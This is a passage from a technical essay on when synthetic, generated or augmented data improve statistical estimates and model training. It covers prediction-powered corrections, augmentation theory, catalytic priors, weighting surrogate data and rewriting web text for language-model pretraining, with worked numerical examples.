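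Byun and colleagues tested the method on four questions about politeness, news headlines on climate change and bills in the US Congress, with two kinds of regression for each. It had the lowest mean squared error in all eight tests. In the best cases with the fewest human labels, it reduced the error by more than half, so the effective sample size was more than double the number of human labels. The intervals kept their coverage, although the theory guarantees this only in large samples. Leaving out the invented texts made the results worse in every test. But when they added the same texts to a version of PPI++, the error did not fall in five of the eight tests. Much of the gain therefore depends on how the method combines the sources. Estimates from the generated data alone were badly biased.

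GPT-4o's labels help here because GPT-4o reads the whole request, while the regression uses only one feature of it. GPT-4o can therefore partly predict how much more or less polite a particular request is than the regression line suggests. If it were given only that feature, and the line were correct, its labels would add nothing, just as pupils without exam results in the earlier example add nothing to a correct line relating exam results to test scores.

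### Putting the correction into a training loss

A neural network learns by minimising a loss $\ell_\theta(x,y)$, the penalty it incurs with weights $\theta$ when the input is $x$ and the label is $y$. Ordinary self-training averages this loss over real and generated labels as if they were equally good. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, proposed a corrected loss:

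$$\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all inputs}}\ell_\theta(x_i,f(x_i))+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled inputs}}\big[\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\ell_\theta(x_i,f(x_i))\big].$$

The first part is the training loss on generated labels for every input. The second part uses the inputs with real labels to measure how far the generated labels distort that loss, and corrects for it. If the learner only estimates an average and the loss is squared error, minimising the two parts together gives the corrected estimate with a weight of 0.9.

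In causal inference, a method is called "doubly robust" if it works when either of two assumptions holds. If the labelled inputs come from a different population than the target, Zhu and colleagues weight the second part of the loss by how much more or less common each input is in the target population. The loss is right on average if either these weights are correct or the generated labels give the correct expected loss for each input.

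In practice, minimising the corrected loss directly could make training unstable, so they phased in the second part during training. One likely reason is the minus sign, which lowers the loss when the network gives low probability to the generator's label on a labelled input. Where that label is wrong, a network flexible enough to memorise the input can push the probability towards zero and lower the loss without limit.

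On about 120,000 photographs from 100 classes, a fifth of them with real labels, the corrected loss raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points over ordinary self-training. On a smaller set with 100 photographs per class and longer training, the two methods were nearly equal. The corrected loss scored 25.3 percent against self-training's 24.9 with half the real labels, and 13.5 against 13.9 with a fifth. Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to the shortage of real labels for measuring the correction.

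They also trained networks to detect objects around a self-driving car. With a sixteenth of the real labels, the corrected loss gave a detection score of 12.3, compared with 11.6 for ordinary self-training. With a quarter of the labels, it scored lower than self-training, 27.5 against 28.4. The generator in these tests had trained on the same real labels used to measure its errors, so the guarantee of an unbiased loss did not apply.

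Theory also gives a reason to expect limited gains. The formula for the lowest possible variance in *PPI++* implies that unlabelled inputs bring no large-sample gain when the learner has all the information the generator has and the learner's model family contains the truth, as in the exam line example. The correction can still help a misspecified learner, and it can make individual training steps less noisy before the network converges.

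### Accepting some bias

Later methods apply the correction to the gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the network's weights. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the gradient's variance low. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, point out that with such unbiased corrections, the variance cannot fall below a fixed amount divided by $n$, however many generated labels there are, unless the real and generated gradients are perfectly correlated. In the essay example, this lower limit is 0.36.

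Their method lowers the floor by giving the real labels a weight $a$ below 1 and letting the generated labels make up the difference. If the generator's bias is $B$, the result has a bias of $(1-a)B$. With unlimited generated labels and a floor of $S/n$, the best weight and the resulting mean squared error are

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n},\qquad \text{error}=a^*\,\frac Sn.$$

When the model's scores are 2 points too high, the best weight on the real labels is 0.92, and the squared error falls only from 0.36 with real labels alone to 0.33. If the scores were half a point too high, the best weight would be 0.41 and the error would fall to 0.15.

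But the analyst doesn't know the bias and has to estimate it from the 100 essays with both marks. That estimate has a standard error of 0.63 points, which is too imprecise to tell a bias of half a point from none. If the model were less than 0.63 points too generous, filling the 900 gaps with no correction would beat the tuned estimate, but the analyst could not reliably tell whether it was. Frankel and colleagues estimate the bias repeatedly during training and adjust the weights each time. In a test with an unbiased generator, their method ended up relying almost entirely on generated labels, and with a biased one it settled on a mixture. They report better results than earlier corrected losses when fine-tuning language models with few human labels, including Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters.

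## What do transformed copies and invented data points add?

An analyst who cannot get more real labels may still know something useful about the problem, for example that the mirror image of a cat also shows a cat. Data augmentation turns this knowledge into extra training examples. These are not new observations, so they help only if the knowledge is right.

### An algorithm with the same name

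Statisticians also use the term for something else. Tanner and Wong (1987), in *The Calculation of Posterior Distributions by Data Augmentation*, gave the name to an algorithm for computing a posterior distribution. Suppose a file contains the heights of 100 adults but not their sex, and an analyst wants to know the average heights of men and women. An exact calculation would have to add up all $2^{100}$ ways of dividing the people into two groups. If the analyst knew everyone's sex, the calculation would be easy. The algorithm therefore treats the missing entries as latent (unobserved) data $z$. With $y$ for the observed data and $\theta$ for the parameters, it alternates between two steps:

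1. Draw latent data from $p(z\mid\theta,y)$. Given the current values for the two averages, this assigns each person a sex at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's height.
2. Draw parameters from $p(\theta\mid y,z)$. Given that assignment, this draws plausible new values for the two averages.

After many rounds, the drawn parameters follow the posterior distribution $p(\theta\mid y)$. The original version kept a whole set of draws at each step. In *From EM to Data Augmentation* (2010), Tanner and Wong describe it as almost identical to a version of the Gibbs sampler, a standard simulation method that alternates between the same two draws.

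The algorithm adds no information, because

$$p(\theta\mid y)=\int p(\theta\mid y,z)\,p(z\mid y)\,dz.$$

The left side depends only on the real data and the model. The right side averages over all possible latent data, so the result does not depend on which values are drawn. As in the parametric bootstrap, simulation replaces a difficult calculation.

### Copies of real examples

In machine learning, the extra examples are often altered copies of real ones. Developers of image classifiers, for example, train on mirrored, rotated and cropped copies of their photographs. They usually apply a new random change each time they use a photograph in training, rather than storing the copies.

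In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) worked out when transformed copies of data help. They consider a group of transformations, a set in which each transformation can be undone by one in the set and applying any two in a row has the same effect as applying one in the set. Mirroring a picture and leaving it alone form a group of two. The main condition is **invariance**, which means that transforming the data leaves their distribution unchanged. For mirroring, each picture must be as likely to occur as its mirror image, even if the two look different.

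Let $f(X)$ be any estimate computed from the data $X$, and let $g$ be a transformation chosen at random. The augmented estimate is the average over all transformations:

$$\bar f(X)=\mathbb{E}_g\,f(gX).$$

Since $gX$ has the same distribution as $X$, $f(gX)$ has the same mean and variance as $f(X)$. The augmented estimate therefore has the same mean as the original, and the same bias. Its variance follows from splitting the variance of $f(gX)$ into two parts:

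$$\operatorname{Var} f(X)=\operatorname{Var} f(gX)=\operatorname{Var}\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\big].$$

The last term measures how much the estimate varies among transformed copies of the same dataset. Averaging over the copies lowers the variance and the mean squared error by this amount, which can't be negative, so averaging never raises either one. The gain can be zero. For example, a picture and its mirror image have the same average brightness, so mirroring doesn't improve an estimate of it.

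Suppose an analyst has 100 portraits and wants to estimate the average brightness of the left cheek in a large population. Brightness has a standard deviation of 10, so the average of 100 left cheeks has a variance of 1. If the population is symmetric, right cheeks have the same true average. Adding a mirrored copy of each portrait puts its right cheek on the left side, so the estimate now averages 200 cheeks. If the two cheeks of a face vary independently, the variance falls to 0.5 and the effective sample size is 200. If their correlation is $\rho$, the variance is $(1+\rho)/2$, so mirroring doesn't help when the two cheeks always match. Chen and colleagues simulated the independent case with lists of 100 numbers whose distribution stayed the same when they reversed the list. Augmentation halved the squared error, as the theory predicts.

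The gain comes from using the same data better. The first estimate did not use the right cheeks, and knowing that faces are symmetric lets the analyst use them too.

The analyst could also have averaged the two cheeks of each portrait without making any copies. More generally, one can restrict the model to functions that respect the symmetry. Chen and colleagues show that this is sometimes more accurate than augmentation. However, it can be hard to build a neural network that ignores rotations, shifts and changes of colour all at once, whereas copies are easy to make.

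Larger groups of transformations can bring larger gains. If swapping any two inputs in a regression with 20 uncorrelated inputs leaves the relationship with the outcome unchanged, all 20 coefficients must be equal. Averaging the fitted coefficients over every reordering of the inputs then reduces their total squared error to a twentieth.

### False and approximate symmetries

A cat turned upside down is still a cat, but a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. If a developer training a network to read digits adds a copy of every image turned by 180 degrees and keeps the labels unchanged, some images of a 6 will be labeled 9. If a turned 6 looks exactly like a 9, half of the training images that look like a 6 will have the label 9, and the network can do no better than guess between the two labels. Its accuracy on sixes and nines falls to 50 percent, which limits its accuracy on all ten digits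 to 90 percent. More real images would not help, because the developer would turn them too.

In a set with equal numbers of sixes and nines, turning every image upside down leaves the mixture of images unchanged but changes which labels go with which images. For classification, the theorem therefore requires that the joint distribution of images and labels stay the same.

Many symmetries hold only approximately. Suppose photographers tend to light faces from the left, so left cheeks are 1 point brighter on average. The augmented estimate for left cheeks then has a bias of half a point, which adds 0.25 to its squared error no matter how many portraits there are. The table gives the mean squared error when the two cheeks vary independently.

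| Portraits | Originals only | With mirrored copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The same copies that help with 100 portraits do serious harm with 10,000, because more data reduce the variance but not the bias. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. They bound the added error by a quantity that grows with the distance between the distributions of the estimates from original and transformed data.

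### Noise as a penalty

Another common kind of augmentation adds random noise to the inputs. This cannot be an exact invariance, because noise always spreads out the distribution of the inputs. It works differently, which is easiest to see in linear regression.

Suppose the model predicts an outcome $y$ from inputs $x$ as $x^\top\beta$, where $\beta$ holds the coefficients. The analyst replaces each $x$ with many copies $x+\varepsilon$, where the noise has mean zero and variance $t$ in each input, independently of the others. The average squared error over the copies is

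$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big(y-(x+\varepsilon)^\top\beta\big)^2=(y-x^\top\beta)^2-2(y-x^\top\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]^\top\beta+\mathbb{E}(\varepsilon^\top\beta)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero, and the last term is $t$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Averaged over $n$ real observations, the training loss is therefore

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i-x_i^\top\beta)^2+t\,\lVert\beta\rVert^2.$$

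This is the loss of **ridge regression**, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. The penalty here is proportional to the variance of the noise. For a single input with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise divides the estimated slope by $1+t$.

Adding noise amounts to assuming that the slope is small, so whether it helps depends on the true slope. Suppose there are 10 observations, with outcomes that scatter around the line with a variance of 36. Without noise, the slope estimate has a mean squared error of 3.6. Noise with $t=1$ halves the estimate. The error then falls to 1.15 if the true slope is 1, but rises to 16.9 if it is 8.

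Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks and other flexible models. If the noise is small, training with squared error on noisy inputs is equivalent to training on clean inputs with the added penalty

$$t\times\text{average of}\ \sum_i\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. In linear regression the slopes are the coefficients, so this is the ridge penalty again. For a curved function, the expansion also gives a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the difference between the network's output and the average outcome for that input. Bishop shows that this difference is itself tiny at the minimum, provided that the data are plentiful and the network is flexible enough, so the term drops out. The remaining penalty favours functions that change slowly when the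 inputs change slightly.

Other alterations penalise some input features more than others. Morisset, Durmus and Hardy (2026), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation*, analyse networks in which only the last layer is trained. If the altered copies keep their labels and their features average to those of the original example, the penalty is $\beta^\top\Lambda\beta$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the features among copies of the same example, averaged over examples. Adding simple noise to the inputs of a linear regression gives $\Lambda=tI$, which penalises every direction equally. Random colour changes penalise reliance on colour but not on shape.

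Augmentation helps most when the copies vary in features that carry little information about the outcome. It hurts when they vary so much in informative features that the added bias outweighs the reduction in variance. Random colour changes should therefore help a network that classifies digits, but harm one that classifies tomatoes by ripeness.

Strong augmentation does not always add much bias. In one simulation, Morisset and colleagues misspecified the learner's model by giving it different features from those that had generated the outcomes. They then made copies in which random noise replaced about four-fifths of the inputs. These copies reduced the test error at every ridge penalty between 0.01 and 1. The variance fell, and the bias increased markedly only when the augmentation was unrealistically strong. They explain that the wrong features had already caused a large bias, so the augmentation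 added little to it. In a test on handwritten digits, where the learner had to fill in a missing patch at the centre of each image, noise and random masking again mainly lowered the variance.

### Invented observations as a prior

Some augmentation adds invented data points instead of transforming real ones. Suppose an analyst already suspects that a coin is roughly fair, and tosses it 10 times to estimate its chance $p$ of landing heads. The analyst can add two invented heads and two invented tails to the data. With $k$ real heads, the estimate changes from $k/10$ to $(k+2)/14$.

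A Bayesian analyst expresses such a belief as a **prior**, a distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood. The likelihood of the real tosses is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$. Multiplying by a prior proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$ gives $p^{k+2}(1-p)^{12-k}$, which is the likelihood of the file with the four invented tosses. In *Catalytic Priors*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trace discussion of priors as data back to at least the 1960s.

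The new estimate has a variance of $10p(1-p)/14^2$ and a bias of $(2-4p)/14$, which gives these mean squared errors:

| True chance of heads | 10 real tosses | With 4 invented tosses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.0128 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.0048 | 0.019 | 2.5 |

If the coin is fair, the four invented tosses halve the squared error, as about 10 more real tosses would. If its chance of heads is 0.95, they quadruple the error, making the estimate only as accurate as one from two or three real tosses. They help whenever the true chance is between about 0.19 and 0.81, so the belief only needs to be roughly right. The belief also matters less as real data accumulate. With 1,000 real tosses and a true chance of 0.95, the invented ones raise the squared error by only 6 percent.

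Adding invented data can also produce the ridge penalty. For each input $j$, the analyst adds one row in which that input equals $\sqrt{nt}$ and all other inputs and the outcome are zero. The squared error on this row is $nt\beta_j^2$, which is the penalty on coefficient $j$ when the loss is a sum over the $n$ observations. In the example with 10 observations and $t=1$, adding one observation with an input of 3.16 and an outcome of zero halves the slope, as the noise did.

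### Invented data from a simpler model

For a coin it is easy to decide which observations to invent, but for a model with dozens of parameters it isn't. Huang, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Catalytic prior distributions with application to generalized linear models*, propose to generate them from a simpler model fitted to the same data. The name refers to a chemical catalyst, since a small amount of synthetic data is enough to make the estimation work. The method has three steps:

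1. Fit a simple model that the real data can support, for example one that ignores most of the inputs.
2. Draw a large number $M$ of synthetic observations from it.
3. Fit the complex model to the real and synthetic data together, giving each synthetic observation a weight of $\tau/M$.

The last step chooses the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log f(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\frac{\tau}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log f(y_j^*\mid x_j^*,\theta),$$

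where asterisks mark the synthetic data. However many synthetic observations there are, together they count as $\tau$ observations. A large $M$ only removes the randomness of the draws. *Catalytic Priors* recommends at least 400 draws, and suggests setting $\tau$ to the number of parameters in the complex model as a simple default.

An early use of the idea came from the US census. The classification of occupations changed between 1970 and 1980, and statisticians used multiple imputation to give people from the 1970 census 1980 codes. They learned how the old and new codes were related from people who had both, but for some old codes there were fewer than 10 such people. With so few, logistic regression, which they used to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, often failed.

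For example, suppose a logistic regression predicts employment from whether a person has a degree, and the data contain five people with degrees, all employed, and five without, all unemployed. Maximum likelihood puts the chance of having a job at 100 percent with a degree and zero without, which requires an infinite coefficient. A simpler model ignores degrees and gives everyone the overall employment rate of 50 percent. The regression has two parameters, so the synthetic data from this simpler model count as two people, one in each group, each half employed and half unemployed. With these data added, the estimated chance of having a job is $5.5/6$, or 92 percent, with a degree and 8 percent without.

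The 2020 paper shows that priors of this kind give a unique, finite estimate as long as both outcomes occur in the real data. In simulations, catalytic priors gave better estimates than maximum likelihood, and their predictions and intervals were generally at least as accurate as those of competing methods. In linear regression, the synthetic data pull the coefficients towards those of the simple model, while ridge regression pulls them towards zero. *Regularization Using Synthetic Data for High-Dimensional Inference* (2024) defines the same weighted estimate without a prior and treats the synthetic data as a penalty.

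The simple model's draws add no information about jobs. The improvement comes from the assumption that the simple model is roughly right, and the low weight limits the damage if it isn't. If the analyst had added 400 synthetic people at full weight, the estimated chance that someone with a degree has a job would have been 51 percent, and the difference between the groups would have almost disappeared.

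The assumption is harder to see when the invented data come from a neural network trained on the analyst's own records. Abdel-Azim and colleagues warn that generators can overfit small datasets. Generators can also miss relationships between variables, as CTGAN did.

Analysts often use such generators to add cases of a rare outcome, which raises the predicted risk of that outcome even if every generated case is realistic. Suppose 1 percent of patients suffer a complication, and an analyst adds generated cases until half of the records show one. This multiplies the odds of a complication in the records by 99. A model trained on those records would predict an 84 percent risk for a patient whose true risk is 5 percent. The ranking of patients stays the same, and dividing the predicted odds by 99 restores the true risks.

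## When does data from another model help, and how much of it should be used?

Most of the generators so far were trained on the analyst's own data. A generator trained on other data usually describes a slightly different population. Suppose the analyst with 100 observations wants the mean for one region. An agency in the neighbouring region has fitted a model to its own much larger survey and offers draws from that model. The draws have the correct standard deviation, 10, but their mean differs from the true mean of the analyst's region by an amount $d$ that the analyst doesn't know.

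### When pooling helps

If the analyst averages $n$ real observations and $m$ draws together, the draws make up $m/(n+m)$ of the file, so the bias is that fraction of $d$. The draws are independent of the real observations, so the variance is $\sigma^2/(n+m)$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 d^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}.$$

The real data alone have an error of $\sigma^2/n$. Pooling lowers the variance by

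$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}=\frac{\sigma^2 m}{n(n+m)},$$

and it helps exactly when the squared bias is smaller than this. Dividing both sides by $\left(m/(n+m)\right)^2$ gives the condition

$$d^2<\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\sigma^2.$$

Pooling 900 draws with 100 real observations helps if the draws are off by less than 1.05 points. With 1,000 real observations and the same number of draws, the limit is 0.46 points. Draws that are off by one point therefore help the small study but harm the large one.

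The right-hand side of the condition is also the variance of the difference between the real and synthetic averages. So pooling helps only when the offset is smaller than the standard error of that difference, and an offset that small is hard to detect. When the offset is exactly at this limit, the usual test finds a significant difference only 17 percent of the time. When it is twice the limit, pooling gives 3.7 times the squared error of the 100 real observations alone, and the test still misses the offset almost half the time. An analyst who tests for a difference, finds none and pools the data can easily make the estimate worse.

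Adding too many draws can reduce the benefit. With 100 real observations and an offset of one point, adding 100 draws lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.75. Adding 900 lowers it only to 0.91, and with an unlimited number the error returns to 1 because the real data no longer have any weight. With 1,000 real observations, the best number of draws is about 53, which reduces the error by less than 3 percent.

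### Giving the synthetic data less weight

The analyst does not have to treat a draw as equal to a real observation. Let the average of the draws have weight $\alpha$ and the average of the real data $1-\alpha$. The mean squared error becomes

$$\alpha^2\left(d^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\right)+(1-\alpha)^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

which is below $\sigma^2/n$ whenever

$$d^2<\left(\frac2\alpha-1\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n}-\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

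With a smaller weight, the draws can be further off and still help. With 100 real observations, 900 draws and a weight of 0.1, the draws help if they are off by less than 4.3 points, compared with 1.05 under pooling. However, a smaller weight also reduces the gain when the draws are good.

If the analyst knew $d$, the best weight would make the effective sample size

$$n+\frac{1}{1/m+d^2/\sigma^2}.$$

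The draws are then worth a fixed number of real observations, however many the analyst already has. For example, 900 draws that are off by one point are worth 90 real observations, and an unlimited number would be worth only $\sigma^2/d^2$, or 100.

| Real observations | Effective sample size, pooled with 900 draws | Best weight on the draws' average | Effective sample size, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
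| 10 | 92 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.47 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 361 | 0.08 | 1,090 |
| 10,000 | 6,253 | 0.009 | 10,090 |

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive these error formulas for several means at once. They use "surrogate data" to mean any cheaper substitute for real data, including a model's outputs. They point out that surrogate data always reduce the error when given the best weight, even if the data are unrelated to the problem. This seems impossible, since the analyst has to choose the weight without knowing $d$.

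They trace it to Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. When there are three or more means to estimate, a rule that chooses the weight from the data can beat the plain averages in every case, because the total distance between the real and surrogate averages gives a usable estimate of how far off the surrogate is. No such rule exists for one or two means. Suppose the analyst estimates 20 means, each real average has a variance of 1, and the surrogate averages, taken over unlimited draws, are each off by 2. An analyst who knew this would give the surrogate a weight of 0.2 and get an average squared error of 0.80. Stein's rule, which has to estimate the weight, gets about 0.83. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of a particular mean can get worse. If the surrogate is very far off, the rule gives it almost no weight and the gain is negligible.

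For neural networks, Jain and colleagues choose the weight by testing several values on real data held back from training.

### Predicting the best mixture

Testing many mixtures is expensive when each test means training a model. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of training data. Let $E_r(n)$ be the excess error of a model trained on $n$ real examples, meaning its error above the lowest that any model could reach. Let $E_s(m)$ be the excess error after training on $m$ surrogate examples, and $E_s(\infty)$ the part that would remain with an unlimited number. The excess error of a model trained on both is then approximately

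$$\alpha^2E_s(\infty)+\left[\alpha^2\big(E_s(m)-E_s(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta}+(1-\alpha)^2E_r(n)^{1/\beta}\right]^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ describes how fast the error falls as data accumulate. For an average, $\beta=1$ and the formula is exact.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training on the real data alone leaves an excess error of 10 percentage points. Training on the surrogate data alone leaves 12 points, 6 of which would remain however many examples the developer added. Under the law, the best weight on the surrogate data is about 0.48, which gives an excess error of 7.3 points. The surrogate data help despite being the worse source because their random errors are independent of those in the real data. To use the law, a developer trains some models on each source separately, fits the curves, and calculates the best weight and the resulting error.

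Jain and colleagues tested the law on film reviews, photographs and the survival of cancer patients, and its predictions were mostly close. In one test the real data were photographs from CIFAR-10, and the surrogate data came from CIFAR-100, which shares no images or categories with it. However, in all the tests outside simulations the surrogate was another real dataset, such as reviews from a different website or male patients in place of female ones, so generated data may behave differently. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) objects that laws for real and surrogate data typically rest on strong assumptions, for instance that both follow normal distributions with different parameters. A language model may leave out rare subjects entirely, and a shift in the mean describes that error poorly.

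Later work has extended the approach to language models. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts the best proportions of text from different domains and then trains new models on text mixed in those proportions. In all four experiments, these models had lower perplexity (they predicted unseen text better) than models trained on mixtures chosen with four earlier laws. The paper studies kinds of text in general, not synthetic text specifically.

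Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, look for the best ratio of synthetic to real data. They prove upper bounds on the error, and these bounds first fall and then rise as the synthetic share grows, like the error of the pooled average. In one type of regression, the amount of synthetic data that minimises the bound grows only about sixfold when the amount of real data grows tenfold, so the best ratio falls as real data accumulate.

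The researchers tested this on brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The learner had to mark areas of damage, and its real training data came from 100 scans. A diffusion model supplied from a quarter to eight times as many synthetic images as real ones. The error was lowest at about two synthetic images for each real one, and larger amounts made the learner worse. Choosing the right ratio mattered more when the researchers deliberately made the synthetic images noisier. Adding real scans instead kept improving the learner.

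The best ratio given by their formula depends on the units of measurement. It was 1.96 for the original images, which seems to match the experiment closely, but 0.12 after the researchers rescaled the images to a variance of 1, which doesn't change their content. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve much better than it supports the formula. The diffusion model had also trained on the same contractor's remaining scans, in a collection of more than 200,000 scans from two contractors, so the synthetic images could carry information about patients outside the learner's 100 scans.

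### Examples of a rare class

Sometimes an analyst needs more examples of only one class, such as cases of a rare complication. Adding generated cases makes a model overstate the risk of the complication, but the analyst may care more about recognising both classes equally well than about the exact risk. Ma and Zhang (2026) adopt this goal in *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning* and measure success by the balanced loss, $\tfrac12L_0+\tfrac12L_1$, where $L_0$ is the learner's average loss on the common class and $L_1$ its average loss on the rare one.

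Suppose common cases make up a fraction $\pi_0$ of the training file and synthetic rare cases a fraction $\pi_s$, with an average loss of $L_s$. The expected training loss is

$$\text{balanced loss}+\left(\pi_0-\tfrac12\right)(L_0-L_1)+\pi_s(L_s-L_1).$$

The middle term is the distortion caused by the imbalance. Adding synthetic cases reduces it, and it disappears when common cases make up half of the file. Each added case also gives more weight to the last term, which is the distortion caused by the generator's errors.

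How much the imbalance matters depends on the slopes of $L_0$ and $L_1$ at the best balanced solution, where the two slopes cancel. Usually neither slope is zero, which Ma and Zhang call local asymmetry. Changing the learner slightly would then help one class and hurt the other, so ordinary training favours the common class, and more rare cases can correct this. If both slopes are zero (local symmetry), the same solution suits both classes and the imbalance does little harm. Synthetic cases then add their errors without any compensating benefit.

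Suppose a blood marker averages $+1$ in sick people and $-1$ in healthy people, with the same spread in both groups. A learner fits a line through zero to predict a score of $+\tfrac12$ for the sick and $-\tfrac12$ for the healthy. Either group alone would give the same line on average, so having 20 healthy people for every sick one does not distort it. Ma and Zhang simulated problems of this kind with 100 rare and 2,000 common cases. Only synthetic cases drawn from the true distribution helped reliably. Cases from SMOTE and the other generators a real analyst could build usually made the learner worse.

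When adding rare cases does help, analysts commonly add enough to make the classes equal in size. This can be the wrong number even in a simple problem. Suppose common cases average 0 and rare cases average 1, both with a variance of 1, and the learner predicts the label, 0 or 1, as a multiple of the measurement. With equal numbers of real cases, the best multiple is 0.33. If nearly all the rare cases instead come from a poor generator that centres them at 0.5, equalising the classes gives a multiple of 0.22, however large the dataset. Adding four times that many synthetic cases brings the multiple back to 0.33, because each one is too similar to the common class and has only part of the effect of a real case. But if the generator also gets a second, unrelated measurement wrong, no number of synthetic cases removes that error.

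An analyst seldom knows which of these situations applies. Ma and Zhang recommend trying a range of amounts around the equalising number and keeping the one with the lowest balanced loss on real cases held back from training. They tested this on data from about 51,000 hospital admissions, predicting death, sepsis and septic shock with two standard classifiers and four simple generators. The best amount varied with the outcome, the classifier and the generator. For deaths, one classifier often did best with only 40 to 60 percent of the equalising number. The tuned amount came close to the best in each case, and augmentation often beat training on the raw records. But an analyst can also correct the imbalance without a generator, by giving the real rare cases more weight. The comparison with raw records doesn't show how much the synthetic cases add beyond that.

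Their theory is also hard to apply to the most common arrangement, in which the generator is trained on the same few rare cases as the learner, because the synthetic and real cases are then not independent. Ma and Zhang suggest training the generator on some of the rare cases and keeping the rest for the learner, but this leaves even fewer for each.

### Where the generator's knowledge comes from

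Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, distinguish generators that draw on an outside source from generators fitted to the data they are meant to supplement. They call using the second kind bootstrapped augmentation, and cite two studies in which it did about as well as or slightly better than copying existing rare cases or using SMOTE. They therefore doubt that it can make a dataset more representative, as some advocates promise.

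One of their examples of a useful outside source comes from medical imaging. Ktena and colleagues wanted diagnostic models that work equally well for different groups of patients and in new hospitals. They trained diffusion models on large outside image collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the diagnostic models would be used. They then generated images with diagnoses and patient characteristics that were scarce in the labelled data. Training the diagnostic models on a mixture of real and generated images made results more even across groups and better at new hospitals. The unlabelled images contained real information about the new hospitals, which the generator turned into labelled examples.

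The other example is text-to-image generators, which tend to ignore parts of a request. They have little chance to learn what a detailed description means, because web images usually come with short or irrelevant captions. Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model on carefully written examples and used it to write new captions for the training images. Image generators trained on these captions followed requests much better. The images were the same as before, and the new information came from the people who wrote the examples.

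The gain is easier to check for an image generator than for a hospital. The generator's developers can measure it directly on public test sets of detailed requests. A hospital needs labelled cases from the patients it wants to serve better, and it often uses synthetic data because it lacks those cases. Testing on its existing patients does not help, because the learner may improve on them and get worse on the others.

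Kulynych and colleagues note that checking a model takes fewer cases than training one, so a developer with hundreds of real cases may be able to test the synthetic data even if training would take thousands. But hundreds may be barely enough. Suppose augmentation raises accuracy for a group from 80 to 83 percent by correcting 6.5 percent of cases and introducing errors in 3.5 percent. The developer needs about 440 labelled cases from that group before the gain is twice its standard error. With 50, the result would be mostly noise. Each real case used for testing is also unavailable for training.

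### Rewriting web text

Developers of language models can measure gains more easily than hospitals can because they have large public benchmarks, but finding the cause of a gain is harder than measuring it. When one language model rewrites web pages for another model's pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), the rewriting may add knowledge from the first model's training data, put the text in a format closer to the benchmark questions, or make the same content easier to learn.

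*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a rewriting system built by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 40 percent synthetic and 60 percent ordinary web text. Compared with web text alone, this mix raised average accuracy on 14 benchmarks from 50.7 to 57.4 percent for the smallest model and from 56.6 to 63.7 percent for the largest. With the mix, the largest model needed 23 billion tokens to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens of web text alone. This comparison leaves out the computation used for rewriting. The system also rewrote a high-quality selection of pages, while the ordinary web text had gone through little selection, so better source pages may account for part of the difference.

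A set of smaller experiments controls for this. Each trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Half of these were real web text of good quality, and only the other half changed:

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same real text again | 45.5% |
| New real text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| Continuations of the real text by an 8-billion-parameter model | 46.2% |
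| Summaries of the real text | 46.7% |
| Rewritten pages of lower quality | 48.6% |
| The same real text, rewritten | 49.2% |
| The full BeyondWeb method | 50.4% |

In *BeyondWeb*, rewriting the text beat repeating it by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the repeated text with new real text gained only 0.7 points. A shortage of text was therefore not the main limit in this experiment, although *BeyondWeb* presents the result as a way past the shortage of good web text. The rewritten pages must have offered something that more web pages of the same kind did not.

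The generator's own knowledge does not seem to be the main reason. When it wrote continuations, it could add whatever it knew, yet the gain over repetition was again only 0.7 points. *BeyondWeb* acknowledges that even this gain may come from the far larger amount of text the generator had seen. The facts in the source pages do not explain the result either, since rewriting pages the learner had already read worked better than rewriting new pages of lower quality.

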